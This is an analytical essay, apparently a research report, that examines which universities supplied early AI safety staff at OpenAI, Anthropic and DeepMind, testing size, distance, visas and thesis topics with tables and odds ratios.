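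Professors have strong reasons to move to industry. 爱范儿 cites a 2026 study of about 42,000 American AI researchers, in which annual pay for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while pay for the equivalent group in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Computing power also matters, especially for safety research on the largest models. According to the same article, Anca Dragan went to DeepMind for the data, computing power and budget that such research needs.

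Many of those on leave may never return. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay in industry, according to 张. In the study, about 70% of the researchers who moved were still at companies five years later, which is consistent with his view. So is Bowman's long sabbatical.

The same study suggests that counting staff from author lists will miss some people. Researchers who moved permanently from universities to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year on average and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish one at all, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute. A professor who joins a safety team in 2026, publishes little and gives up their university post could do years of alignment research without appearing on a roster built from papers, whichever university trained them. Bowman and Grosse are easy to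 follow partly because they have kept publishing and have university pages that mention their work at Anthropic.

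## Whether the size of the universities explains the counts

The three labs' early safety rosters contain 54 different people. Four of them have doctorates from Stanford and two from Berkeley. The table below counts each person once, under the first lab whose roster includes them, so the six people on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rosters appear only under OpenAI. In each cell, the first number counts doctorates and the second counts degrees of any level.

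| University | OpenAI | Anthropic | DeepMind | All three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stanford | 3 / 5 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 6 |
| Berkeley | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 3 |
| MIT | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 |
| NYU | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Toronto | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Mila, Oxford and Cambridge | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Other universities | 2 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 6 |
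| No doctorate | 3 / – | 2 / – | 0 / – | 5 / – |
| Unknown | 14 / 14 | 16 / 17 | 8 / 8 | 38 / 39 |
| People | 23 | 20 | 11 | 54 |

Stanford leads on both counts, and MIT ties with Berkeley when any degree counts. The doctoral origins of 38 of the 54 are unknown, so Stanford's share could be from 7% to 78%, and Berkeley's from 4% to 74%.

University size would explain Stanford's lead if the labs simply hired more people from bigger universities. Testing this requires data on where the labs' other employees studied and how many people each university trains.

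### Alumni across whole companies

AMiner (2023), a Chinese research database, traced the education of the 87 people whom OpenAI credited with ChatGPT. Nearly nine in ten had technical jobs, but only five are on the early safety rosters, so the list mostly covers the safety staff's colleagues. Mortensen published counts for OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2024. *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* covered 3,531 employees, and *How Many People Work at Anthropic (Claude)?* covered 1,035.

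| University | ChatGPT contributors | OpenAI, late 2024 | Anthropic, late 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stanford | 14 | 192 | 69 |
| Berkeley | 10 | 167 | 56 |
| MIT | 7 | 107 | 37 |
| NYU | 1 | 41 | at most 12 |
| Oxford | 1 | 40 | 18 |
| Cambridge | 5 | at most 32 | 18 |
| Toronto | 1 | at most 32 | at most 12 |
| Mila | not listed | not listed | not listed |

The top three are in the same order in every column and in the more recent chart summarised by Briefly, which has Stanford ahead "by a wide margin", then Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. That chart uses online profiles collected by workforce.ai, and Briefly warns that it is not a full picture of the workforce.

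None of these sources is very reliable about individuals. AMiner lists Chelsea Voss with two Stanford degrees, but Voss's own blog lists MIT. Correcting that entry would lower Stanford's count to 13 and raise MIT's to eight. AMiner also gives Long Ouyang of OpenAI's Reflection subteam a Stanford doctorate, which may well be right. But AMiner describes its data as automatically compiled by software, so the counting rules exclude that data and Ouyang stays in the "unknown" row.

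Mortensen's figures have problems too. His timeline gives Anthropic seven employees in 2021, although 25 people wrote its interpretability paper that December. He also lists Stanford's business school separately, with 21 people at Anthropic, and doesn't say whether the 69 includes them.

AMiner also counted the staff who had joined OpenAI straight from university, which the later counts did not. There were eleven among the 87, five of them from Berkeley and three from Stanford. The two universities together account for 73% of these new graduates, compared with 28% of the whole team.

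### Why the same alumni can be 31% or 13%

Mortensen's OpenAI count includes 466 alumni of Stanford, Berkeley and MIT. His percentages for the three universities add up to about 31% of the staff, but 466 is 13% of the 3,531 employees he reports.

The difference comes from the number that each count is divided by. Mortensen gives Stanford's 192 alumni as 13.0%, so he divided by about 1,480. The figures for Berkeley and MIT imply the same number. He doesn't explain why he used it, but the most likely reason is that many profiles don't name a university. His Anthropic figures have the same problem. The top three universities account for 34% of about 470, or 16% of 1,035.

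The better percentage depends on where the people left out studied. It is about 31% if they attended the same mix of universities as everyone else, and 13% if none of them went to the top three. Mortensen's percentages for fields of study imply a base of about 2,250, so at least that many profiles apparently include some information about education. A third possible figure is therefore 21%, which is 466 as a share of that base.

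OpenAI's headcount is also uncertain. Clay's *OpenAI* (2025) put it at 5,527 in June 2025, and Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2025) put it at 2,659 a month later. Unify's page also places 5,012 people in New York, nearly twice its own total for the company. Combining an alumni count from one of these sources with a headcount from another can double or halve a university's share of staff.

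The figure of 466 may count some people twice, because someone with degrees from both Berkeley and Stanford may appear under each, and a correct denominator wouldn't fix this. Such people are common. In *Undergrads of Top CS PhDs*, Gao (2025) found that 32 of Stanford's 338 doctoral students in computer science had first degrees from Berkeley and 26 had them from MIT. If a lab hired only Stanford doctorates from a group like that, about one in ten recruits would also be a Berkeley graduate.

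The choice of base also matters for the safety rosters. The four people known to have Stanford doctorates are 7% of all 54 people, the base the counting rules use, but 36% of the 11 whose doctoral university is known. The 36% figure is a fair estimate only if those 11 are typical.

### High counts and high odds

A study of company founders shows one way to separate a university's size from its success. In *The Best US Universities for Unicorn Founders*, Strebulaev (2026) counted the founders of unicorns, private start-ups that reach a value of at least $1 billion. Stanford leads with 147, followed by MIT with 117 and Harvard with 86. But those universities also produce many founders whose companies never become unicorns, so Strebulaev drew a random sample of founders with venture capital, matched by the year of their first funding round, and divided each university's share of unicorn founders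 by its share of that sample.

The University of Utah has the highest ratio, 3.36, meaning its share of unicorn founders is more than three times its share of the comparison group. The ratio is 1.93 for MIT, 1.65 for Stanford and 1.13 for Harvard, which is barely above average. The University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan have many unicorn founders, but their ratios are below 1.

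Even with this method, the results depend on the dataset. In *The Unicorn Founder Board* (Strebulaev 2026), a dataset of 4,485 founders from a month earlier, Stanford has 444 founders rather than 147, and Harvard is ahead of MIT.

The over-representation ratio applies the same calculation to safety staff:

ratio = (university's staff ÷ all staff) ÷ (university's candidates ÷ all candidates)

A ratio of 1 means that a university's share of the labs' safety staff equals its share of the people the labs could have hired, but it is hard to decide who those people were.

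Strebulaev ranked only universities with at least ten unicorn founders, because a ratio based on a few people can change greatly with one more. No university reaches ten here. Stanford comes closest, with six people when any degree counts.

### Computer science doctorates as the base

People with new doctorates in computer science are an obvious pool of candidates. American universities awarded 1,252 of these doctorates in 2020–21, according to federal data used in College Factual's *2023 Most Well Attended Computer Science Major for a Doctorate* (2023). *Top 20 doctorate-granting institutions ranked by total number of research doctorate recipients*, a table from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), reports 2,595 doctorates in a somewhat broader field for 2024.

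For Stanford in 2020–21, the ratio is (4 ÷ 11) ÷ (36 ÷ 1,252), or 36.4% divided by 2.9%, which is 12.6. The table repeats this calculation for the other universities, using the 11 people whose doctoral university is known. NYU is too small to appear in either ranking, so the table lists the maximum number of doctorates it could have awarded and the minimum ratio that follows.

| University | Early safety staff with doctorates | Computer science doctorates, 2020–21 | Ratio | Computer science doctorates, 2024 | Ratio |
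|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stanford | 4 | 36 | 12.6 | 55 | 17.2 |
| Berkeley | 2 | 51 | 4.5 | 44 | 10.7 |
| NYU | 1 | at most 16 | at least 7.1 | at most 27 | at least 8.7 |
| MIT | 0 | 49 | 0 | 85 | 0 |
| Toronto | 0 | outside the US | 0 | outside the US | 0 |
| Mila | 0 | outside the US | 0 | outside the US | 0 |
| Oxford | 0 | outside the US | 0 | outside the US | 0 |
| Cambridge | 0 | outside the US | 0 | outside the US | 0 |

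Four universities have no confirmed staff, so their ratios are zero with or without British and Canadian doctorate figures. Those figures would matter if someone traced even one staff member's doctorate to any of the four. Including foreign doctorates in the pool would raise the ratios for Stanford, Berkeley and NYU by the same factor.

Stanford is first in both years, but second place depends on the year. NYU is ahead of Berkeley in the 2020–21 figures because of one person, Deep Ganguli, whose doctorate wasn't in computer science. NYU as a whole isn't a small university, and in 2015 it awarded 430 doctorates across all fields, more than Princeton's 373, according to infoDOCKET.

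The ratios are high partly because the pool is broad. Colorado Technical University awarded the most computer science doctorates of any American university in 2020–21, with 70, and nobody on the rosters is known to have studied there. If a lab hired only from famous departments, and chose among them purely by size, all of those departments would have high ratios.

Berkeley looks ordinary when the comparison is limited to the four American universities, which account for seven of the known doctorates. If the labs had chosen among those four in proportion to their 2020–21 doctorates, Berkeley would have about 2.3 of the seven, MIT 2.3 and Stanford 1.7. Berkeley actually has two and Stanford four. Berkeley's ratio of actual to expected doctorates is about 0.9 on the 2020–21 figures and 1.4 on the 2024 figures. Stanford's is above 2 in both years.

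The unknown records could greatly reduce the ratios. In the worst case, all 38 people with an unknown doctoral origin have doctorates from other universities. Stanford would then have four of 49 doctorates, a ratio of 2.8 on the 2020–21 figures, and Berkeley would have two, a ratio of 1.0. Stanford is therefore over-represented relative to its share of American computer science doctorates whatever the missing records contain, but Berkeley may not be.

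### Other fields and larger samples

Computer science is the wrong field for comparison for at least five of the 11, who took their doctorates in physics, mathematics or computational neuroscience. The years don't match well either. For example, Dario Amodei finished his doctorate in 2011, according to The Daily Princetonian's *‘Very sharp, very ambitious’* (2026).

Adding mathematics, statistics and the physical sciences to computer science gives a pool of 9,966 doctorates in 2024. Berkeley awarded 203 of them, MIT 200 and Stanford 155. Stanford's ratio rises to 23 and Berkeley's falls to 9, while NYU's is at least 7.5.

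NCSES counted 678 doctorates at Berkeley, 652 at MIT and 638 at Stanford across all of science and engineering. The totals are close, so size can't explain why Stanford has four known safety staff with doctorates and MIT has none. If doctorates are a fair measure of size, it also can't explain why OpenAI has almost twice as many Stanford alumni as MIT alumni.

The company-wide counts are large enough for a better test. The universities of Michigan and Wisconsin and Purdue University awarded the most science and engineering doctorates in 2024, and none of them is among the 15 universities with the most alumni at OpenAI. Dividing each university's alumni at OpenAI by its computer science doctorates in 2024 gives:

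| University | Alumni at OpenAI | Computer science doctorates, 2024 | Alumni per doctorate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Berkeley | 167 | 44 | 3.8 |
| Stanford | 192 | 55 | 3.5 |
| NYU | 41 | at most 27 | at least 1.5 |
| MIT | 107 | 85 | 1.3 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 89 | 77 | 1.2 |
| Illinois (Urbana-Champaign) | 33 | 80 | 0.4 |

Relative to the number of doctorates each university awards, Stanford has more than eight times as many alumni at OpenAI as Illinois. Dividing both figures by OpenAI's headcount wouldn't change this ratio.

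Leaving undergraduates out of the pool favors Berkeley, because the alumni counts include people with only a first degree and Berkeley teaches several times as many undergraduates as Stanford or MIT. Only 2% of the 59,565 computer science degrees that American universities awarded in 2020–21 were doctorates. Including undergraduates would lower Berkeley's ratio compared with Stanford's and MIT's, probably by a lot. Size could therefore explain some of Berkeley's presence at OpenAI, but not Stanford's.

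### Safety papers as the base

Doctorates measure how many researchers a university trains, but few of those researchers know anything about AI safety. The number of safety papers a university publishes might be a better guide to the pool of suitable people. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. It lists Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the biggest producers. American and Chinese organisations make up the rest of its top ten, so Toronto, Mila, Oxford and Cambridge are outside it. Google ranks first for highly cited articles, followed by Stanford and MIT.

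ETO's article gives ranks but no totals for individual universities, so it is possible to work out only which way the ratios would move. With computer science doctorates from 2020–21 as the base, Stanford's ratio is 2.8 times Berkeley's. With papers as the base, it would be

2 × (Berkeley's papers ÷ Stanford's papers)

since Stanford has twice as many of the known doctorates. If the two universities published equally, Stanford's ratio would be twice Berkeley's. If Stanford published twice as much, they would be level, and if it published even more, Berkeley would move ahead. ETO names Stanford but not Berkeley among the largest producers, which suggests that Berkeley published less. Changing the base would then help Berkeley, and could put it first. MIT would look worse than it does already: it is one of the largest producers of safety papers and has no known doctorate on the rosters.

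ETO's definition of safety covers far more than alignment and interpretability. The main groups of papers it found include work on gender bias, algorithmic fairness and data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data). A university could publish hundreds of such papers without training anyone OpenAI's Reflection subteam would have wanted to hire. Counting only alignment papers might change the ranking, especially Berkeley's place in it, because Berkeley has a research centre devoted to alignment.

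Papers are also a doubtful measure of size. If Berkeley had unusually good teachers of alignment, it would publish more alignment papers and supply more safety staff. Dividing one by the other could then give a ratio of 1, as if nothing were unusual about Berkeley. Doctorates in a broad field don't have this problem, because a few people working on safety barely change a university's total.

### Safety staff and their colleagues

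Strebulaev compared unicorn founders with other founders rather than with all graduates. The equivalent here is to compare safety staff with other employees of the same labs. If Stanford and Berkeley are just as prominent among those other employees, their prominence among safety staff needs no explanation specific to safety.

This comparison uses the ratios among the Stanford, Berkeley and MIT counts rather than percentages of the company or the roster, because the totals for both are unreliable. Each source counts the three universities in the same way, so the ratios don't depend on those totals. The table includes degrees of any level because the company-wide figures do.

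| Group | Stanford | Berkeley | MIT | Stanford and Berkeley as a share of the three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early safety staff | 6 | 3 | 3 | 75% |
| ChatGPT contributors | 14 | 10 | 7 | 77% |
| OpenAI, late 2024 | 192 | 167 | 107 | 77% |
| Anthropic, late 2024 | 69 | 56 | 37 | 77% |

The safety staff have almost the same balance as everyone else. Correcting AMiner's mistake about Voss lowers the ChatGPT figure to 74%. Leaving out Anthropic's founders, whose degrees are easier to find than other people's, removes three people from Stanford and one from MIT, but the share for safety staff stays at 75%. Leaving out DeepMind, which has no company-wide count, lowers that share to 73%.

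The close agreement could be partly chance, because the numbers are so small. The Wilson interval for nine of 12 runs from 47% to 91%, so safety teams might have favoured Stanford and Berkeley over MIT considerably more or considerably less than their companies did. The comparison also assumes that degrees from the three universities are equally easy to trace.

Stanford leads Berkeley by six to three among safety staff, a higher ratio than the 192 to 167 in OpenAI as a whole. But if nine people were drawn at random from the two universities in OpenAI's proportions, six or more would be from Stanford about a third of the time. Oxford's absence from the safety rosters is no more surprising. OpenAI has 547 alumni of Stanford, Berkeley, MIT, NYU and Oxford combined, 40 of them from Oxford. The safety rosters have 13 confirmed connections to the same five universities, and if 13 were drawn at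 random in OpenAI's proportions, there would be a 37% chance that none was to Oxford.

Comparing research staff alone would be fairer than comparing whole companies, which include salespeople and recruiters. discovr's *Anthropic London Research Engineering Talent Map*, a recruiter's report with data from December 2025, covers 61 of Anthropic's research engineers. It says the team leans towards Berkeley, Stanford and MIT but gives no numbers for any of them. In that report, 46% of the engineers have doctorates. About 37% of the ChatGPT contributors do, so a pool made up only of people with doctorates would miss most of each group.

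There is no sign that early safety teams drew more on Stanford and Berkeley than the labs as a whole did. They could have, but this comparison would not show it if they hired more from all three universities and less from everywhere else. Stanford and Berkeley account for 28% of the ChatGPT contributors and somewhere between 17% and 89% of early safety staff, a range too wide to tell whether their share of safety staff was higher or lower.

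## Whether distance explains the counts

Distance, unlike university size, might explain why OpenAI has almost twice as many alumni from Stanford as from MIT. Graduates tend to work near where they studied, so even an ordinary San Francisco employer would probably have more staff from Stanford than from MIT.

### Where graduates find work

Conzelmann, Hemelt and colleagues (2022), in *Grads on the Go*, used LinkedIn's alumni pages to find where recent students of 2,600 American colleges and universities lived. About 50% were in the metropolitan area nearest their college, and 67% were in the same state. Those shares were lower, at 36% and 43%, for students from the most selective four-year colleges. LinkedIn users might not be typical, but for 209 public universities the share staying in the state was, on average, only about two percentage points lower than in government employment records.

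People with doctorates are more mobile than most graduates. Sumell, Stephan and Adams (2009), in *Capturing Knowledge*, studied 10,932 people who finished science and engineering doctorates in the United States between 1997 and 1999 and already had a job with a named company. Only 36.7% were staying in the state where they had trained. The Bay Area kept an unusually large share of its own PhDs. Of the 706 it trained, 416 (59%) took jobs there, compared with 238 of 614 (39%) in Boston. But 70% of the 1,369 PhDs hired by Bay Area companies had trained elsewhere.

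California's pull was still strong in the following years. The National Science Board's *Patterns of Mobility of New S&E PhDs into the Business Sector* (2018) covers nearly 57,000 people who went from a doctorate into American industry between 2001 and 2015. California kept 71% of those it trained, compared with 46% for Massachusetts. The Pacific region, which is mostly California, employed 27% of the 2001–05 graduates and 34% of the 2011–15 graduates, although it trained nearly the same share of both groups.

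Computing follows a similar pattern. Of 2024 computing doctorate recipients with definite plans, 33% were staying in the same state and 38% would work in the western United States, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*.

### Two pairs of universities and two cities

If distance matters, Berkeley and Stanford should be better represented at the San Francisco labs than at those in London, and the reverse should be true of Oxford and Cambridge. In the table of early safety rosters, the first number in each cell counts doctorates and the second counts degrees of any level.

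| University | OpenAI and Anthropic, San Francisco | DeepMind, London |
|---|---:|---:|
| Berkeley or Stanford | 5 / 8 | 1 / 1 |
| Oxford or Cambridge | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MIT, for reference | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| Unknown | 30 / 31 | 8 / 8 |

The usual way to summarise the first two rows of such a table is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (Berkeley and Stanford in San Francisco × Oxford and Cambridge in London) ÷ (Berkeley and Stanford in London × Oxford and Cambridge in San Francisco)

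A ratio of 1 means that nearness makes no difference, and a higher ratio means that labs favour their neighbours.

The odds ratio doesn't depend on how big the universities or labs are. Suppose the San Francisco labs employ 60 people from Berkeley and Stanford and 10 from Oxford and Cambridge, while DeepMind employs 10 from Berkeley and Stanford and 60 from Oxford and Cambridge. The odds ratio is (60 × 60) ÷ (10 × 10), or 36. If Berkeley and Stanford tripled in size and sent three times as many people to both the San Francisco labs and DeepMind, the ratio would be (180 × 60) ÷ (30 × 10), which is still 36. Doubling DeepMind's staff would double both of its numbers, so the ratio would also stay at 36.

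A large ratio would prove that location matters, but because of the same cancellation, it would not rule out Berkeley and Stanford having other advantages. If they sent three times as many people to both cities because they teach alignment unusually well, the ratio would still be 36.

A large ratio would also be unsurprising. Of the PhDs in the National Science Board's data, 7,805 trained and worked in the Pacific region and 2,212 trained and worked in New England. Only 293 moved from the Pacific region to New England, and 786 moved the other way. These figures, all from one country, give an odds ratio of (7,805 × 2,212) ÷ (293 × 786), or about 75. A ratio of 10 for the AI labs would mean they recruited from much further away than ordinary companies do.

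The actual ratio for the safety rosters can't be calculated because both Oxford and Cambridge cells are zero. Adding 0.5 to every cell, a common remedy, gives 3.7 for doctorates, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to about 275. The 3.7 is meaningless here because the two Oxford and Cambridge cells are now equal and cancel out, so the result shows only that more Berkeley and Stanford graduates have been traced at two labs than at one.

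Better records could change this. If three of the eight DeepMind staff with unknown doctorates had trained at Oxford or Cambridge, and none of the 30 in San Francisco had, a split at least that extreme would happen by chance about 5% of the time. All 38 records would need checking, because someone at OpenAI with an Oxford doctorate would count against the pattern.

### What whole companies can add

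The company-wide counts are larger, but they cover only the San Francisco side. Mortensen lists 125 Berkeley and Stanford alumni at Anthropic in late 2024 and 36 from Oxford and Cambridge, a ratio of about 3.5 to one. The odds ratio would be above 1 if DeepMind had more than 29 Oxford and Cambridge alumni for every 100 from Berkeley and Stanford. For the odds ratio to reach 75, DeepMind would need about 22 Oxford and Cambridge alumni for each one from Berkeley or Stanford.

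DeepMind probably passes the lower threshold. Business Insider reported in 2016 that DeepMind seemed to be hiring more researchers from Oxford and Cambridge than the American technology companies were, and that all three of its founders had studied or worked at one of those universities. This evidence is about the company as a whole rather than its safety team.

The 36 Oxford and Cambridge alumni at Anthropic may not all have worked in San Francisco either. Mortensen places 50 of the company's 1,035 employees in Britain and only 446 in California. If many of the 36 worked in the London office, the San Francisco staff included fewer than 36 of these graduates, and the true odds ratio is higher.

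University College London (UCL) is closer to DeepMind than Oxford or Cambridge is. It is in the same city, and Google DeepMind (2017) named it first among the institutions where its staff held affiliations. A table restricted to Oxford and Cambridge therefore misses some of DeepMind's local hiring. If UCL is a major source of safety staff, nearness could matter a great deal in London even if few recruits come from Oxford and Cambridge.

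### MIT as a reference

MIT is far from both San Francisco and London, so comparing it with Berkeley and Stanford can help separate nearness from other advantages. Berkeley and Stanford are also far from London. If they still supplied more staff per graduate there than MIT did, their nearness to San Francisco could not fully explain their counts.

The known records show one recruit with a doctorate from Berkeley or Stanford and none from the third university, which is far too little evidence of a preference. Berkeley and Stanford awarded 64% of the three universities' computer science doctorates in 2020–21, so a lab with no preference among the three would pick a Berkeley or Stanford graduate 64% of the time. Even if every recruit from the three came from Berkeley or Stanford, it would take seven of them to bring the probability of that happening by chance below 5%, or five using the 2024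 doctorate figures.

DeepMind as a whole is large enough for this test. It had more than 400 people with PhDs by 2017, according to Business Insider, but it doesn't publish where they studied.

Distance from San Francisco might explain why, per computer science doctorate awarded in 2024, Berkeley and Stanford together have 2.9 times as many alumni as MIT at both OpenAI and Anthropic. BestHub's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires*, based on 1,680 résumés, implies a similar figure of 2.8, though it is not a strong source.

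Ordinary migration would produce an even larger gap. In the National Science Board's data, 77% of PhDs trained in the Pacific region took industry jobs in that region, as did 17% of those trained in New England, so a Pacific PhD was 4.5 times as likely to work there. If MIT's graduates behaved like other New England PhDs, distance could account for Berkeley and Stanford's entire lead at the two companies, and MIT would be doing better than expected.

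MIT's graduates may not be typical. Sumell and colleagues found that engineers from top-ranked departments were about five percentage points less likely to stay in the state than otherwise similar engineers. If more than about 27% of MIT's industry-bound PhDs would normally go to the Pacific coast, distance would explain only part of the gap. At 33%, for example, it would produce a ratio of 2.3 instead of the observed 2.9. The alumni counts also include people with only a first degree, whose movements may differ, so the calculation shows that distance could explain the gap but doesn't prove that it does.

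Proximity alone doesn't explain the counts. The University of California, Davis is about 100 km from San Francisco, but Mortensen lists only 13 of its alumni at Anthropic, compared with 18 from Oxford. Distant universities also differ greatly. MIT has about three times as many alumni at OpenAI per computer science doctorate as the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, although Illinois is closer to San Francisco. Graduates staying near Illinois can't explain that gap, because only 3% of the Champaign-Urbana area's industrial PhDs stayed there in the late 1990s. Labs or applicants must care about something besides location, such as a university's reputation or what it teaches.

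The usual effect of distance may not fully explain how many safety staff trained locally. Of the eight people on the OpenAI and Anthropic safety rosters whose doctoral university is known, five trained at Berkeley or Stanford. If each had a 30% chance of having trained locally, the rate Sumell and colleagues found among Bay Area hires, five or more would be local only about 6% of the time. But doctoral universities are more often known for public figures, several of these people had other jobs before joining a safety team, and four of the five worked at OpenAI.

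### Visas and offices

Oxford graduates usually need a visa to work in San Francisco, and most Stanford graduates need one to work in London. An odds ratio across the two cities therefore combines the effects of distance and immigration rules. The MIT comparison largely avoids this problem, because MIT and Stanford graduates face the same rules in each country.

Immigration rules matter especially in computing, where people on temporary visas earned 62% of American doctorates in computer and information sciences, according to ITIF (2024). Across science and engineering, 85% of visa holders finishing doctorates reported that their next job or postdoc was in the United States. But in the study by Sumell and colleagues, temporary residents were about six percentage points less likely than similar citizens to take a job in the state where they trained. Foreign students may therefore reduce movement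 between San Francisco and London but increase it between San Francisco and Boston.

Frontier AI labs draw staff from other countries. Anthropic had 17 alumni of the University of Waterloo in Canada and 14 of the University of Washington in Seattle, though Seattle is much closer to San Francisco. By 2017, DeepMind had staff of more than 60 nationalities.

A bigger problem for recent comparisons is that most of DeepMind's own staff now work in North America. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* estimates that 56% of them were there in March 2026 and 26% were in Northern Europe. The exact split is uncertain, because that estimate implies only about 1,000 people in Northern Europe, while City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* reports around 2,000 in Britain alone.

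Counting Californian staff as Londoners would make location look less important than it is. In the example with an odds ratio of 36, suppose DeepMind also had a Californian office with 60 people from Berkeley and Stanford and 10 from Oxford and Cambridge. DeepMind's combined counts would be 70 and 70, and the odds ratio would fall to 6. Later counts should therefore record each person's office. Google DeepMind now lists offices in Toronto, Montreal, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so the same method could show whether the University of Toronto, Mila, NYU and MIT supply more staff to the offices near them.

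### Students and labs that chose the Bay Area

Some people study in the Bay Area because they already want to work there. That ambition led to both the university and the job, so living near a lab does not explain why they work there. Sumell and colleagues found that people returning to an employer they had worked for before graduate school were about ten percentage points more likely to stay in the state where they trained, presumably because many had chosen a university near that employer.

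Among the early safety staff, Nisan Stiennon, Sam McCandlish and Sam Bowman all chose Stanford before OpenAI existed, so they can't have gone there to be near it, though they could still have wanted a career in Silicon Valley. Dates can't rule out that motive for later recruits, since a student who entered Berkeley in 2020 could have had a particular safety team in mind.

Companies may also open offices where researchers already are. Sumell and colleagues suggest that cities that train many skilled people attract companies looking for them, and that those companies then attract more skilled people. CDO Magazine reported that Pip White, Anthropic's head of northern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, gave Britain's "exceptional pool of AI talent" as one reason for the company's larger London office.

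If OpenAI opened in San Francisco partly because Berkeley and Stanford had trained people it wanted, some of the apparent effect of distance is due to the universities themselves. Even a perfect count of staff could not separate the two, because it would cover only the labs that were founded, in the places they chose. Anthropic adds little independent evidence because its founders came from OpenAI, which was already in San Francisco. The comparison therefore rests on about two location decisions, OpenAI's in 2015 and DeepMind's in 2010.

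### Safety jobs in London

OpenAI and Anthropic now employ researchers in London, which allows a better test of distance than comparing Anthropic with DeepMind. Two offices of the same company have roughly the same reputation and research interests. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) advertises a post on the company's alignment team. By April 2026 Anthropic had more than 200 people in London, including around 60 AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). Those safety researchers outnumber the 54 people on the early rosters of all three labs, although Anthropic may define safety more broadly.

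OpenAI's London research group is smaller. City AM put it at around 30 researchers and reported that the office's work would include safe model development. RTÉ reported in *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* that the company has about 200 London staff across all jobs and that the new office will have room for 544.

If distance explains most of Berkeley and Stanford's lead, Oxford, Cambridge and UCL should supply many more of the recruits in London, and Berkeley and Stanford should supply only about as many per graduate as MIT. If Berkeley and Stanford stay well ahead of MIT there, they must have some other advantage. Anthropic's London team may be large enough to test this. Suppose that 12 of the 60 researchers had doctorates from Berkeley, Stanford or MIT. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for a lead over MIT only if at least ten of the 12 came from Berkeley or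 Stanford, using the 2024 doctorate figures, or at least 11, using the 2020–21 figures.

Such a count should leave out people who transferred from San Francisco, since they would bring their Californian degrees. It should also mark those who came from DeepMind. Zeki Data, a British data company, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining ground in the market for AI researchers while Google DeepMind was losing it (Fortune, 2026). If Anthropic fills its London office with former DeepMind staff, the office's mix of universities will reflect DeepMind's, just as that of Anthropic's first team partly reflected OpenAI's. The cleanest evidence would come from people whose first safety job was in London and who had never worked in OpenAI's or Anthropic's San Francisco office.

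## Whether Berkeley and Stanford trained safety researchers or gathered them

Berkeley and Stanford may be ahead of MIT at the San Francisco labs just because they are nearby. Another possible explanation is that they taught students to do alignment research when hardly anyone else did, and the labs hired those students for what they had learned. If so, the early staff with doctorates from the two universities should have written theses on safety or a closely related subject, and the research groups that taught them should be older than the labs' safety teams. Students of equal ability and interest in AI risk should also have been less likely to join a safety team if they studied elsewhere.

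But a university can supply staff without training them. It may gather people who already care about safety, or someone else may recruit its students while they are there.

### What the early staff wrote their theses on

Thesis records show that Geoffrey Irving, Long Ouyang and Tom Henighan have doctorates from Stanford. With the six people already known to have Berkeley or Stanford doctorates, that makes seven from Stanford and two from Berkeley. Eight of the nine wrote a thesis.

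None of the six Stanford theses is about AI safety:

- Irving's *Methods for the Physically Based Simulation of Solids and Fluids* (2007) is a computer science thesis, written under Ron Fedkiw. Irving was writing about debate at OpenAI 11 years later.
- Stiennon's *The moduli space of real curves and a Z/2-equivariant Madsen-Weiss theorem* (2013) is the algebraic topology thesis already mentioned. His adviser was Søren Galatius.
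- Ouyang's *The effect of learning on learning* (2015) is a psychology thesis, written under Noah Goodman.
- Sam Bowman's 2016 thesis, in linguistics, is the one on neural network models for text.
- McCandlish's *Depth perception in holography* (2017) is a physics thesis, under Eva Silverstein, on the equivalence between theories with gravity and theories in fewer dimensions.
- Henighan's *Couplings of phonons to light and one another studied with LCLS* (2017) is also a physics thesis, under David Reis. Phonons are vibrations in a crystal.

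Some of this training was probably useful. Bowman already knew how to build language models, and Ouyang's psychology training suited a team that wanted people who could run experiments on humans. But neither of them would have learned about alignment from writing his thesis.

The seventh person from Stanford, Daniel Ziegler, left a doctorate in machine learning. He applied to OpenAI because he enjoyed building things and wanted to help shape the development of AI, according to *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). As an undergraduate and master's student at MIT, he had studied formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should (METR, *Daniel Ziegler*).

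The Stanford thesis closest to safety is Jacob Steinhardt's *Robust learning* (2018), written under Percy Liang. It is about getting reliable estimates from data that may contain bad entries. Steinhardt, who isn't on the rosters, then joined the Berkeley faculty.

Berkeley's two theses are much closer to AI safety. Rohin Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, written under Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, is about alignment. Shah argues that a robot can learn what people want from the state of the world, because people have already arranged it to suit themselves. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have taken care not to knock it over. By January 2021 Shah was on DeepMind's safety team, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021).

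Paul Christiano's thesis is harder to classify. Christiano's *Manipulation-resistant online learning*, under Umesh Vazirani, is about algorithms that learn from many untrusted users, some of whom are trying to manipulate the results. It starts from a standard model in which an algorithm makes a series of decisions and suffers a loss after each one. The usual goal is to keep its "regret" small:

regret = total loss − total loss of the best fixed strategy in hindsight

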